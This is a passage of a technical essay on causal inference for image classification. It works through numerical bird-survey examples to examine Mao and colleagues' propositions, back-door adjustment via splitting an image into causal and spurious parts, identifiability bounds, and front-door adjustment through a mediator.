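Mao and colleagues describe P(Y|X) as containing "both causal and spurious information". It is tempting to read this as a sum, with a causal part that one could keep and a spurious part that one could subtract. The difference between the two quantities is

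P(y|x) − P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) [P(u|x) − P(u)]

For water pictures, the difference is +0.24 in the source and −0.24 in the target, so it isn't a probability. It also contains P(y|x,u), the annotator's response to the picture, which the causal effect averages. If the annotators ignored the notes, the difference would be zero however strongly backgrounds and sites were associated. So one can't find and remove a spurious component of a trained network's output without knowing how the annotators respond to U.

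### Propositions 1 and 2

Bayes' rule shows which of these quantities depend on how images arise:

P(u|x) = P(x|u) P(u) / P(x)

P(x|u) is the share of records from site u that show picture x. It depends on the teams' habits, which belong to the image's mechanism, and the arrow from S to X allows that mechanism to differ in the target. The other two ingredients, P(y|x,u) and P(u), depend only on the labelling and on the distribution of concepts, which Mao and colleagues hold fixed. The target's ordinary prediction is therefore

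P*(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P*(u|x)

and only the weights P*(u|x) are new. In the survey they take the prediction from 0.84 to 0.36.

Proposition 1 states that P*(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X) for any pair of models that fits the graph. That is too strong, and it should read "need not be equal". Mao and colleagues argue that conditioning on the image opens the path S → X ← U → Y. But an open path only permits an association. As Pearl and Bareinboim put it, the independence then "may or may not hold". The two predictions are equal in at least these cases:

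- The target produces images exactly as the source does. An arrow from S marks a possible difference, so the graph still applies.
- The labeller ignores U, so that P(y|x,u) is the same for every u.
- The picture gives U away. If a picture shows a lighthouse, and lighthouses stand only on the coast in both environments, the coast has weight 1 in both.

An extra assumption can restore the strict inequality, namely that the model is "faithful", meaning that its variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021), a work on causal models in physics, uses this assumption to show that P(y|do(x)) and P(y|x) differ for some x and y in the graph without the node S. In the graph with S, the same assumption makes P(Y|X) differ between the environments for at least some images.

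Proposition 2 holds as stated. Write the back-door formula for the target and replace the two fixed ingredients by their source values:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P*(y|x,u) P*(u) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u) = P(y|do(x))

The graph gives the same result because intervening on the image removes the only arrow from S. The first rule of do-calculus then lets us drop s from P(y|do(x), s).

The algebraic proof makes it easier to see that the labelling function and the distribution of concepts must both stay fixed. If the target's annotators follow a new handbook or no longer receive the notes, the labelling function changes, so the entries in the table and the effect change too. The distribution of concepts would change if, for example, only 20% of the target's records came from the coast. The effect of a water picture would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the more probable label would switch to "landbird".

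The second requirement is rather demanding. Mao and colleagues' concept vector includes whatever makes the object a waterbird, so a lower frequency of waterbirds in one region is enough to violate the requirement. Class frequency must be one of the most common ways in which two image collections differ.

### Invariance is not accuracy

Mao and colleagues propose P(Y|do(X)) as a surrogate for P*(Y|X), the prediction one would like to make in the target. In the survey, the surrogate probability of "waterbird" for a water picture is 0.6, while the true value is 0.36. Predicting the label with the larger causal effect gives "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for trees, which is right 36% of the time in the target; the opposite rule would be right 64% of the time. The source classifier gives the same answers, because its probability of "waterbird" for a water picture, 0.84, is also above one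 half. Removing the confounding therefore changes the predicted probabilities but not the labels.

The change in confidence does matter. Log-loss on one record is −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the label that turned out to be correct, so it punishes confident mistakes. Using the causal effect in the target costs on average

−0.36 ln 0.6 − 0.64 ln 0.4 = 0.770

The table compares this with three alternatives, and adds an environment in which the background matches the site half of the time.

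| Prediction | Source (90% match) | No association (50% match) | Target (10% match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, P(Y\|X) | 0.440 | 0.838 | 1.236 |
| Causal effect, P(Y\|do(X)) | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.770 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Best predictor for that environment | 0.440 | 0.673 | 0.653 |

The causal effect is less overconfident than the source classifier and has lower loss whenever the match rate is below about 72%. But it beats a constant prediction of 0.5 only when the match rate is above about 42%, so in the target the designer would do better to ignore the picture and always predict 0.5.

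In the middle column, where the match rate is 50%, the causal effect is the best possible predictor. The picture carries no information about the site there, so P*(u|x) = P(u) and the two weightings coincide. The further a target is from this condition, the worse the causal effect can be as a surrogate for P*(Y|X). Proposition 2 guarantees that the causal effect is the same in every environment, but it does not limit how far that effect can be from P*(Y|X).

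### When the causal predictor is the safest choice

The usual argument for causal prediction concerns worst-case error. The designer doesn't know which target environment to expect, so chooses the predictor whose largest error over all possible targets is smallest. Two well-known results give conditions under which this predictor is a causal one.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, assume that some subset of the input features is invariant, meaning that the distribution of the label Y given those features is the same in every environment, including the target. They prove that predicting from this subset alone minimises the worst-case squared error over all targets that share the invariance and satisfy a technical condition on densities. This is because for any target there is a second one, with the same labels and invariant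 features, in which the remaining features are pure noise. The invariant predictor does equally well in both, and no predictor can beat it in the second. They stress that source data cannot test the assumption about the target, and they doubt that anyone can say much about unseen environments without such an assumption.

They also show that the direct causes of Y form an invariant subset if nobody intervenes on Y. But their causal models have independent noise terms, which excludes a hidden cause of both image and label. With such a cause, the survey's only feature, X, is not invariant, since P(Y|X) changes from 0.84 to 0.36. The overall frequency of the labels does stay the same if the environments differ only in their match rates, since half of the records are labeled "waterbird" at every rate. The invariant subset is then empty, and the predictor given by the theorem is the constant 0.5.

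Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, do allow a hidden confounder H. Their model for the outcome is

Y = f(X) + ξ, with ξ = h(H, ε_Y)

where ε_Y is independent noise and ξ has mean zero. The causal function f then has the same squared error in every environment, because its error is just ξ, whose distribution does not depend on how X arises. Suppose that at least one possible target makes X independent of H. In that target ξ is no help in predicting from X, so any other function does at least as badly as f. It follows that f has the smallest worst-case error.

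The survey has a target of this kind, the one with a 50% match rate, yet the causal effect is not the safest choice because the additivity condition fails. The average label is additive here, since a water picture raises the probability of "waterbird" by 0.2 at either site. But the label can only be 0 or 1, so the residual Y − f(X) depends on the picture. Its mean square is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18 when background and site match, and 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30 when they do not. The squared error of the causal effect therefore rises from 0.192 in the source to 0.288 in the target, while the constant 0.5 has an error of 0.25 everywhere.

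This obstacle applies to classification in general. Adding the same ξ to f(0) and f(1) must give 0 or 1 both times, which is possible only if the picture has no effect on the label or determines it completely. Either way, there is no effect left for a confounder to obscure.

The causal effect can still be the safest choice for a narrower set of targets. Suppose the match rate can be anything from 50% to 100%, so that the target can weaken the association between background and site but never reverse it. The causal effect's largest log-loss is then 0.673, which occurs at 50%, where no predictor can do better. If the match rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, the causal effect's largest log-loss is 0.795, and a constant prediction of 0.5 has the lowest worst-case loss. Among benchmarks, the test sets of Waterbirds and the ten-class Colored MNIST remove the association found in training, whereas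 the two-class Colored MNIST reverses it, which is a much harder test for any method that aims to estimate P(Y|do(X)).

Other work also finds that the causal or invariant predictor can be the wrong choice:

- *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that causal solutions guard against interventions of any size, and so are typically not optimal when interventions are moderate, especially with hidden confounders.
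- *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a predictor using every stable feature can have a larger worst-case error than one using fewer.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor tuned to an assumed set of targets has a worst-case error no larger than the causal function's if the real targets belong to that set. If they do not, however, its worst-case error can be larger. They also prove that, for linear predictors, the causal function is the unique best choice when the inputs can shift without limit in every direction. Pixel values have a fixed range, so that result gives little reason to prefer the causal function for image classification.

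### Proposition 3: two surveys with the same data

So far we have computed the causal effect from a table that the designers never see. They have only the pictures and labels, and for the source these amount to four numbers:

| | "Waterbird" | "Landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Trees | 0.08 | 0.42 |

To prove Proposition 3, we need two models that fit the graph and these four numbers but give different values for the effect. The definition of identifiability in *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (2012) also requires every combination of observed values to have a positive probability, as it does here.

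The survey is the first model of the pair. In the second, the sites and pictures are the same, but the annotators never read the notes. They write "waterbird" on 84% of water pictures and 16% of tree pictures, whatever the site. Both models produce the same four numbers, but the effect of a water picture is 0.6 in the first and 0.84 in the second, so the source data do not determine the effect.

Adding a weak confounder to the second survey gives it the same graph as the first, which it arguably lacks without one. Suppose the annotators write "waterbird" on water pictures with probability 0.85 on the coast and 0.75 in woodland, and on tree pictures with probability 0.25 on the coast and 0.15 in woodland. The source data are again the same (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.84), but the effect is 0.80.

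The disagreement matters in practice because the source classifier will be right 84% of the time in the target if the annotators ignore the notes, but 36% of the time if they read the notes as in the original survey.

Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, gives an even starker pair of models, both with strong confounding. In each, X = −U/2, where U is a hidden standard normal variable. The outcome is Y = −X² + U² in the first model and Y = X² + U²/2 in the second. Substituting U = −2X gives Y = 3X² in both, so the observed data are identical. But setting X to x from outside gives an average outcome of 1 − x² in the first model and x² + 1/2 in the second, so x = 0 gives the highest average outcome in the first and the lowest in the second.

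### How far the data narrow the effect

Non-identifiability does not mean that the data are useless. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give bounds that need no assumptions about the confounder:

P(x,y) ≤ P(y|do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x,y′)

where y′ stands for any label other than y. To see why, imagine putting a water picture into every record. Half of the records had one already, so their labels stay as they are, and they contribute 0.42 to the share of "waterbird" labels. The other half had trees. Nobody knows what their annotators would have written about water, so these records contribute something between 0 and 0.5. The effect is therefore between 0.42 and 0.92.

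Tian and Pearl show that such bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires further assumptions. Here the range includes 0.5, so the source data do not settle which label the causal effect favours. The true value is 0.6 because 36% of the tree records would have been labelled "waterbird" with a water picture (0.42 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.6).

The width of the range is 1 − P(x), the share of records that did not contain x. For a water picture this is one half, but only because the example has two possible pictures. In a real dataset, x is an exact arrangement of pixels. Suppose x appears once among a million different photographs, with the label "waterbird". If we take these frequencies as the probabilities, the bounds are 0.000001 and 1. For a photograph that is not in the training set, they are 0 and 1.

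Sorting the photographs into a few groups, such as "shows water", narrows the bounds but makes the question vaguer. Showing the annotator "water" could mean showing any of many thousands of pictures, which may have different effects on the label.

The outlook for accuracy in the target is just as poor if we have only the graph and one source environment. The same four numbers could come from annotators who ignore the picture and follow hidden information that happens to agree with the source's pictures 84% of the time. The selection diagram also allows a target where the pictures always disagree with that information, and the source classifier would be wrong on every record there.

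Assumptions about the labelling can tighten the bounds. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that replacing trees with water never changes the label from "waterbird" to "landbird". Tree records labelled "waterbird" would then keep that label after the replacement, which raises the lower bound from 0.42 to 0.5.

Another assumption is smoothness, and Zhang shows how to use it. Suppose that, for any value of the confounder, changing the picture from trees to water changes the probability of "waterbird" by at most 0.2. The tree records have a "waterbird" rate of 0.16, so with water their rate would be between 0 and 0.36. The bounds on the effect then narrow to 0.42 and 0.60, with the true value at the upper end.

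For inputs with many possible values, Zhang assumes that the average outcome differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. The analyst has to choose L in advance, because the data do not reveal it. Without some such restriction, Zhang notes, only the trivial range is available for inputs that are rare or absent in the data, which include almost all photographs.

L is hard to choose for images. Two photographs with similar pixel values can show different birds, while shifting a photograph slightly to the left can change most of its pixels. An L large enough to be safe would probably leave the bounds close to 0 and 1. Distances between learned representations may be more meaningful, but the result then depends on what information the representation keeps.

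### Information from outside the images and labels

Since more pictures of the same kind cannot settle the matter, the designer needs something else. The main possibilities are these:

- **A record of the confounder.** With the site notes, back-door adjustment gives the effect directly. Mao and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could record everything in the concept vector for natural images.
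- **An experiment on the labelling.** The designers could pair pictures with site notes at random and have the annotators label the result. This carries out the intervention, so it estimates P(Y|do(X)) without any adjustment. It requires annotators who still work as they did for the original dataset.
- **A mediator.** This is a variable through which the image has its whole effect on the label, as front-door adjustment requires. Nguyen and colleagues think one is easier to find for images than an instrument (a variable that influences the image but has no other connection with the label) or a proxy for the confounder.
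- **An outside influence on the images.** Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, use variables such as the hospital or the location, which they need only during training. They obtain a predictor that is worst-case optimal under shifts in those variables, even when the causal function itself is not identifiable. Their model has a numerical outcome with an additive error, so it does not carry over directly to class labels.
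- **Further environments.** Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, study a confounded binary input and label with two sources. One source shares the target's labelling and the other shares its way of producing inputs. Together they guarantee that the best classifier's error in the target is at most 18%, although neither source would be enough to fix the target's distribution.
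- **Assumptions about the image's contents.** Mao and colleagues take this route. They assume that an image divides into a part that the labeller acts on and a part that carries the confounding, and that a neural network's representation can stand in for the first.

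## Splitting the image into causal and spurious parts

Image datasets rarely include records like the bird survey's site notes, so Mao and colleagues treat the part of the image that carries the confounding as if it were a recorded confounder, and adjust for it. This also eases the problem that each exact photograph appears only once, because many photographs can share a shape or a background.

### The expanded graph and the three assumptions

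The causal factors Z are what the labeller acts on, such as the shape of a waterbird. The spurious factors W are the lower-level signals, such as patches of blue water or the texture of feathers. The expanded graph has these arrows:

- W → Z, because Z "refines" the low-level signals into something a person can interpret;
- Z → Y, because the labeller uses Z to choose the label;
- W ← U_XY → Y, because a hidden cause affects both the spurious factors and the label;
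- Z → R and W → R, because a neural network computes the representation R from the whole image.

Two missing arrows matter more than any of these. W has no arrow to Y, so the background does not directly affect the label. The hidden cause has no arrow to Z, so it can influence the causal factors only through W.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. A hat marks a probability that a neural network computes.

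1. **Decomposition.** X = (Z, W), and the data arise as the expanded graph describes.
2. **Sufficient representation.** If r₁ is a representation of (z₁, w₁) and r₂ a representation of (z₂, w₂), then r₁ ≠ r₂ whenever z₁ ≠ z₂. In other words, the encoder never gives the same vector to two images with different causal factors.
3. **Selective prediction.** Let r be a representation of x = (z, w), and let x′ = (z′, w′) be a second image. Then P̂(y|r, x′) = P(y|z, w′).

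The third is unusual. If the network receives the representation of a waterbird on land and a second picture that shows a landbird on water, it must output the share of "waterbird" labels among records that show a waterbird on water. So it has to take the shape from the first picture and the background from the second, and ignore everything else in both.

The third assumption makes the second almost redundant. If the encoder gave a waterbird shape and a landbird shape the same vector r, the network would have only one output for r and x′, and that output could not equal two different label probabilities. So whenever the third assumption holds, the encoder distinguishes all the causal factors that affect the label.

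### The proof line by line

The derivation has six steps:

P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(z, w))  (1)

= P(y|do(z))  (2)

= Σ_w′ P(y|z, w′) P(w′)  (3)

= Σ_z′,w′ P(y|z, w′) P(z′, w′)  (4)

= Σ_x′ P̂(y|r, x′) P(x′)  (5)

= Σ_r P̂(r|x) Σ_x′ P̂(y|r, x′) P(x′)  (6)

Line 1 is the decomposition: setting the image means setting both of its parts.

Line 2 drops the intervention on W by Rule 3 of do-calculus. As *The Do-Calculus Revisited* states the rule, we may delete do(w) here if W and Y are independent given Z in the graph without the arrows into Z and W. In that graph, W's only arrow goes into R, where it collides with the arrow from Z, so W has no open path to Y. An arrow from W to Y would invalidate this step.

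Line 3 is back-door adjustment for the effect of Z. It is valid because Z does not affect W and W blocks the only back-door path, Z ← W ← U_XY → Y. An arrow from the hidden cause U_XY directly to Z would open a second back-door path that W does not block. The formula also requires positivity for the combinations of z and w′, which is a serious problem for images and is discussed in a separate section below.

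Line 4 replaces P(w′) with the sum of P(z′, w′) over z′, which adds the second image's causal factors, z′, to the formula without changing its value. This lets the designer sample whole images instead of isolated backgrounds.

Line 5 uses the third assumption to replace the true probability with the network's output. The second assumption ensures that r stands for a single z. Line 6 averages over the representations that the encoder might produce for x. Under the assumptions, the inner sum is the same for all of them, so averaging doesn't change the result, though in practice it may smooth out some of the network's errors.

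### A worked adjustment

Suppose that every picture shows a waterbird shape or a landbird shape, over water or over land, and that half of all pictures show water. The table gives the share of records with the label "waterbird":

| | Over water | Over land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird shape | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Landbird shape | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The adjusted value for a waterbird shape is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.89, and for a landbird shape it is 0.11. Neither value depends on the background of the picture being classified. For a waterbird shape, an ordinary classifier that sees the whole picture would output 0.98 or 0.80, depending on the background.

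A classifier that ignores the background completely can still give probabilities that depend on the source, so looking only at the shape is not the same as adjusting. If 90% of waterbird shapes in the source are over water, the share of them labeled "waterbird" is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962. In a target where the rates in the table still hold but only 10% of waterbird shapes are over water, the share is 0.818.

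Since the graph has no arrow from W to Y, the gap between 0.98 and 0.80 must come from the hidden cause. Suppose the annotators see a site note, which reads "coast" for 95% of water pictures and 5% of land pictures, and "woodland" for the rest. They call a waterbird shape a waterbird 99% of the time if the note reads "coast" and 79% of the time if it reads "woodland". They call a landbird shape a waterbird 21% and 1% of the time, respectively. These numbers reproduce the table (for example, 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.98). Half of all notes read "coast", so the true effect of a waterbird shape is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.89, which the adjustment also gives without using the notes.

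The adjustment doesn't change any labels in this example because all four rates are already on the correct side of 0.5. If the rate for waterbird shapes over land were 0.40 instead of 0.80, the ordinary classifier would label those birds as landbirds, but the adjusted value would be 0.69.

### From the formula to a program

Training has two phases. First the designer obtains an encoder for P̂(R|X), either by training a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, or by taking a network that someone has already trained. Mao and colleagues argue that both kinds of encoder keep the information in Z, a claim that needs its own examination later. The second phase trains the readout P̂(Y|R, X′):

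1. Draw a training image x with its representation r and label y.
2. Draw a second image x′ at random from the same category as x.
3. Adjust the readout so that it predicts y better from r and x′.

The readout receives x′ as a "bag of patches", small pieces cut from the image, and passes them through three "random" convolution layers. A convolution applies the same small filter all over an image, and the filters here presumably keep their random starting values. The program joins the layers' output to r, and a two-layer fully connected network predicts the label. For Colored MNIST, where the input is small, Mao and colleagues leave out the convolutions.

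To classify a new picture x, the program draws 10 representations r of it. For each r, it draws 256 images x′ from the whole training set, whatever their category. It averages the readout's 2,560 outputs and chooses the label with the highest average. The readout is small, so this takes much less computation than running a full network 2,560 times. Most ready-made encoders always return the same vector for a given picture, so drawing ten representations matters mainly for the VAE.

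In the worked example, 256 images are plenty. The output is 0.98 for half of the x′ and 0.80 for the rest, so the average has a standard error of about 0.006. Real datasets vary more. Mao and colleagues report that accuracy in new environments generally improves when the number of sampled images exceeds the number of classes, but they use 256 images for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

The published algorithm multiplies each output by P̂(r|x) and P(x′), even though drawing r and x′ from those distributions already gives them the right weights. This is harmless for x′, because every training image has the same weight. For r, following the line literally would apply the probability weighting twice, whereas the theorem requires a plain average over the samples.

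Partial dependence plots average over some inputs in this way to show how a model's output changes with the others. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such a plot estimates a causal effect if the averaged inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. It also notes that if the output is a sum f(r) + g(x′), averaging over x′ gives f(r) plus a constant. The averaging thus removes only the network's dependence on x′, so any dependence of f(r) on the background of the original picture remains.

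The method for skin images in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) has a similar final step, but it averages over a learned dictionary of M spurious patterns instead of sampled images. It gives each pattern the weight 1/M, whereas back-door adjustment requires the patterns' actual frequencies. If the dictionary for the worked example held three water patterns and one land pattern, the result for a waterbird shape would be 0.935 instead of 0.89. Sampling whole training images avoids this problem.

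### Does an image divide in this way?

Mao and colleagues call their assumptions "relatively mild", but concede that the first makes "strong claims about the generative process" and may not hold in all settings. They believe it is a good approximation in many practical settings.

Leaving out the arrow from W to Y assumes that the background does not directly affect the label. In the worked example, the annotators read site notes. A second group without notes could produce exactly the same table by letting the background sway them. For this group, the effect of a picture of a waterbird over land is 0.80, because they would label it at that rate in any record, but the formula still gives 0.89. The two groups produce identical data even when the designer observes Z and W perfectly, so the split resolves the ambiguity of Proposition 3 only by assumption. That assumption fails in the earlier survey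 of blurred photographs, where the water itself made annotators more likely to write "waterbird".

The missing arrow from the hidden cause to Z is harder to accept. In the original graph, the concept vector produces the object's core features, so we would expect an arrow from it to the shape. Suppose that 90% of coastal birds and 10% of woodland birds have a waterbird shape, that 95% of coastal pictures and 5% of woodland pictures show water regardless of the bird, and that the annotators use their site notes as before. Among waterbird shapes, the share of "waterbird" labels is 0.97. Adjusting for the background lowers this to about 0.92, but the true effect is 0.89. The adjustment removes only some of the confounding because the background is only a proxy for the site.

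Mao and colleagues answer that Z is "a direct function of W" and so has no confounding of its own. If this is literally true, W does block every back-door path. But then each w′ can occur with only one z, and line 3 requires label frequencies for combinations that never occur. The designer needs Z to vary when W is fixed, for reasons unrelated to the hidden cause. Chance differences in which bird flies past a given background would meet this requirement, but differences between sites would not.

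*Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) divides the image without this arrow. The label is a function of the causal part alone, Y = h(C_causal), while the image depends on the causal part, the spurious part and the environment. The probability of the label given the causal part is then the same everywhere, so no averaging is needed. In the worked example, the two columns of the table would be equal. The approach suits datasets in which the image determines the label, and its only difficulty is finding C_causal.

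Chen (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* that assumptions strong enough to single out one interventional distribution are rarely warranted in image generation. In Chen's task, unlike classification, the image is the outcome and an attribute such as age is the cause. Chen proposes fitting a family of models that agree with the data but differ in how strong the confounding is, then looking at how much their answers vary, which would make sense for classification too. For the two groups of annotators above, this method would give both 0.80 and 0.89 for a waterbird over land.

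### What a bag of patches leaves in

The third assumption requires the network to ignore both the causal factors z′ of the second image and the spurious factors w in the representation of the first. The patches are meant to make it ignore z′. Cutting an image into pieces destroys its overall shape and, in Mao and colleagues' view, leaves mostly local features that are often spurious, such as colour, texture and background.

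Tests on scrambled pictures suggest that shuffling the patches preserves quite a lot of information about the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut 800 ImageNet pictures into a grid, shuffled the pieces and showed each picture for a fifth of a second to people, who chose among 16 categories. They also tested image networks. With a six-by-six grid, people kept 76% of their original accuracy. A ResNet-50 (a standard image network) kept 28% with basic training and 62% with a modern training recipe, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. The pictures were unusually easy, because the researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Mao and colleagues also use only a sample of patches and pass them through weak filters, so their readout probably extracts less. Still, a bill or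 a webbed foot fits into one patch, and a labeller might well use either to choose the label.

The same experiments raise doubts about treating local features as spurious in general. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away the texture, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy, and it depended far more on local shape than on texture. They also found that models for medical images rely mostly on colour, and models for satellite images more on texture. If a dermatologist judges a lesion by its colour, colour belongs in Z. A method that assigns colour to W and averages over it would discard some of the information the dermatologist used.

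### Limited capacity is an argument, not a proof

To meet the second demand, Mao and colleagues rely on the small size of the readout. They reason that once the readout has learned W from the patches, learning W again from R will not reduce the loss further, so it will use its limited capacity for Z, which it can get only from R.

The first step is correct if the patches and the representation come from the same picture, because W is then available from both and the second copy is redundant. But the loss is equally low if the readout gets W from R without using the patches, so the argument needs a reason why the readout would use the patches instead. The available evidence suggests, if anything, that it would use R. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label equally well, a network may mainly use one of them, and tends to use the one that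 is easiest to decode before training. This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found about availability. Here the background may be very easy to decode from R, which comes from a trained encoder, while the patches have been through random filters.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) use a method similar to Mao and colleagues' in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They train a small model and a large model together, hoping that the small one will absorb the simple, biased patterns, and then use only the large one. They describe the difference in capacity as a "soft incentive" and warn that the separation may not be clean, so they add two things that Mao and colleagues' readout lacks. The first is a separate loss for the small model, which encourages the pair to use the small model for whatever it can learn. The second pushes the two models to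 extract features that are independent given the label.

Clark and colleagues also tried training the small model first, then freezing it and training the large one alongside it. This always worked badly, with accuracy sometimes close to chance. They think the small models had learned far more than the bias, so the large model avoided valid ways of doing the task. Low capacity does not guarantee that a model learns only spurious features, either.

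Networks with two inputs can also use those inputs in unintended ways. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied a simplified network with one encoder for each kind of input, say images and text, whose outputs are added together. They prove that a jointly trained network learns to use only some of the inputs, namely those that happen to match their encoder's random starting weights better. The theorem assumes that both encoders learn from scratch, so it does not cover Mao and colleagues' readout. It does show that giving a network a separate branch for some information does not guarantee that the branch will learn it.

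Details of training that appear nowhere in the third assumption can matter as well:

- Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A complex feature is worth learning only when it saves more in describing the labels than it costs to describe, so networks tend to move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows.
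- *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, on digits with an added spurious pixel. Ordinary gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and Muon, a newer optimiser, did better when it was bright.

The theorem requires an exact equality, but capacity is only one of several factors that affect what a network learns. The same readout might therefore satisfy the third assumption with one dataset size or optimiser and violate it with another.

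### What the training pairs teach the network

Mao and colleagues describe the training pairs in two ways. When explaining the readout's design, they say the representation and the second image come from the same picture, but their algorithm draws the second image from the same category. This difference matters a great deal for the third assumption.

When the representation and the patches come from the same picture, their backgrounds always match during training. The readout can then learn P(y|z, w) perfectly whether it takes w from the representation or from the patches, and the training data can't distinguish the two. At test time the two backgrounds usually differ. A readout that uses the patches gives the adjusted value of 0.89 for any waterbird shape. If it uses the representation instead, the 256 second images make no difference, and it gives 0.98 over water and 0.80 over land, as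 an ordinary classifier would.

With pairs from the same category, the two pictures share a label and otherwise have nothing to do with each other, so r and x′ are independent given y. By Bayes' rule, the best possible prediction is then

P(y|r, x′) ∝ P(y|r) · P(y|x′) / P(y)

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark et al., 2019) derives the same kind of product for combining a biased model with a better one. This product does not in general equal P(y|z, w′), because the second image acts as independent evidence about the label rather than as a new background for the first.

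In the worked example, let half of all birds have a waterbird shape, with 90% of waterbird shapes over water and 90% of landbird shapes over land. Then 90.2% of water pictures and 9.8% of land pictures have the label "waterbird", so a second image with water multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 0.902/0.098 ≈ 9.2, and one with land divides them by 9.2. Suppose first that the representation shows only the shape. For a waterbird shape, the odds are 0.962/0.038 ≈ 25.3, and the trained readout outputs 0.996 with a water image and 0.733 with a land image. The third assumption requires 0.98 and 0.80. The outputs average 0.86, close to the required 0.89, and this average does not depend on the picture's own background.

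The result is worse if the representation also encodes the background, as it does with most encoders. A waterbird over land then starts from odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The output is 0.974 with a water image and 0.303 with a land image, for an average of 0.64, compared with 0.92 for a waterbird over water.

| What the readout has learned | Waterbird over water | Waterbird over land |
|---|---|---|
| Third assumption holds | 0.89 | 0.89 |
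| Same-picture pairs, background taken from r | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Same-category pairs, r shows the shape only | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Same-category pairs, r shows shape and background | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In the last row the background makes a difference of 28 points, compared with 18 for an ordinary classifier. The argument from capacity fails at its first step because the background of x′ is not the background of x. Learning W from the patches therefore does not make the copy in R redundant, and the readout can reduce its loss by using both. Clark and colleagues' methods lead to the same product but work differently. Their two models receive the same example, so information that both extract gets counted twice, which creates pressure during training to remove it from one of them. In Mao and colleagues' algorithm the independence comes from shuffling the pictures, which puts no such pressure on the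 readout.

These figures are for a readout that has learned its training pairs perfectly. A small readout may not, and if it neglects the background in R, its behaviour will be closer to the third row. The results are also less certain because the test pairs combine arbitrary categories. In training, both pictures in a pair always come from the same class, but with 1,000 equally common classes, this is true of only about one test pair in 1,000. When the representation comes from a picture of a dog and the patches clearly show a fire engine, the training examples don't determine what the output should be.

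## Estimating the effect through a mediating variable

Mao and colleagues treat part of the image as if it were a recorded confounder. Other researchers use a mediating variable, which lies between the image and the label. If the image influences the label only through this mediator, and the designer can observe it, front-door adjustment may give P(Y|do(X)) without any record of the confounder. The usual candidate for the mediator is the image's semantic content, such as the fact that it shows an elephant, whether in a photograph or a sketch.

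### The conditions and the formula

Write M for the mediator. It satisfies the front-door conditions if

1. every directed path from X to Y (one whose arrows all point towards Y) passes through M;
2. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y;
3. there is no open back-door path from X to M.

The simplest graph that meets them is X → M → Y with a hidden U that affects X and Y but not M. Nguyen and colleagues derive the formula as follows. (The main text of their paper has X in place of M in condition 2, but the appendix states it correctly.)

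P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|do(x)) P(y|m, do(x))  (1)

= Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|do(m), do(x))  (2)

= Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|do(m))  (3)

= Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m, x′) P(x′)  (4)

Line 1 splits the cases by the value of the mediator M. Line 2 makes two replacements. By condition 3, nothing confounds X and M, so P(m|x) can replace P(m|do(x)). By condition 2, nothing confounds M and Y once x is fixed, so setting m can replace observing it. Line 3 drops do(x) because, by condition 1, the image affects the label only through M. Line 4 applies back-door adjustment to the effect of M. The only back-door path is M ← X ← U → Y, and the image blocks it. The x′ in the inner sum runs over all images, regardless of which image x we want to classify.

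### A survey with traced outlines

Suppose the annotators in the bird survey no longer see the photographs. An assistant, who never reads the site notes, traces the bird's outline from each photograph, and the annotator receives the outline and the note. The outline is the mediator. Half of the records come from the coast, and 90% of coastal photographs and 10% of woodland photographs show a waterbird. The assistant is careless and draws a waterbird outline for 80% of waterbird photographs and 20% of landbird photographs. The annotators write "waterbird" with these probabilities:

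| | Coast | Woodland |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird outline | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Landbird outline | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The designers have the photographs, outlines and labels, but not the notes. They can compute the share of "waterbird" labels for each combination of photograph and outline:

| | Waterbird photograph | Landbird photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird outline | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Landbird outline | 0.46 | 0.14 |

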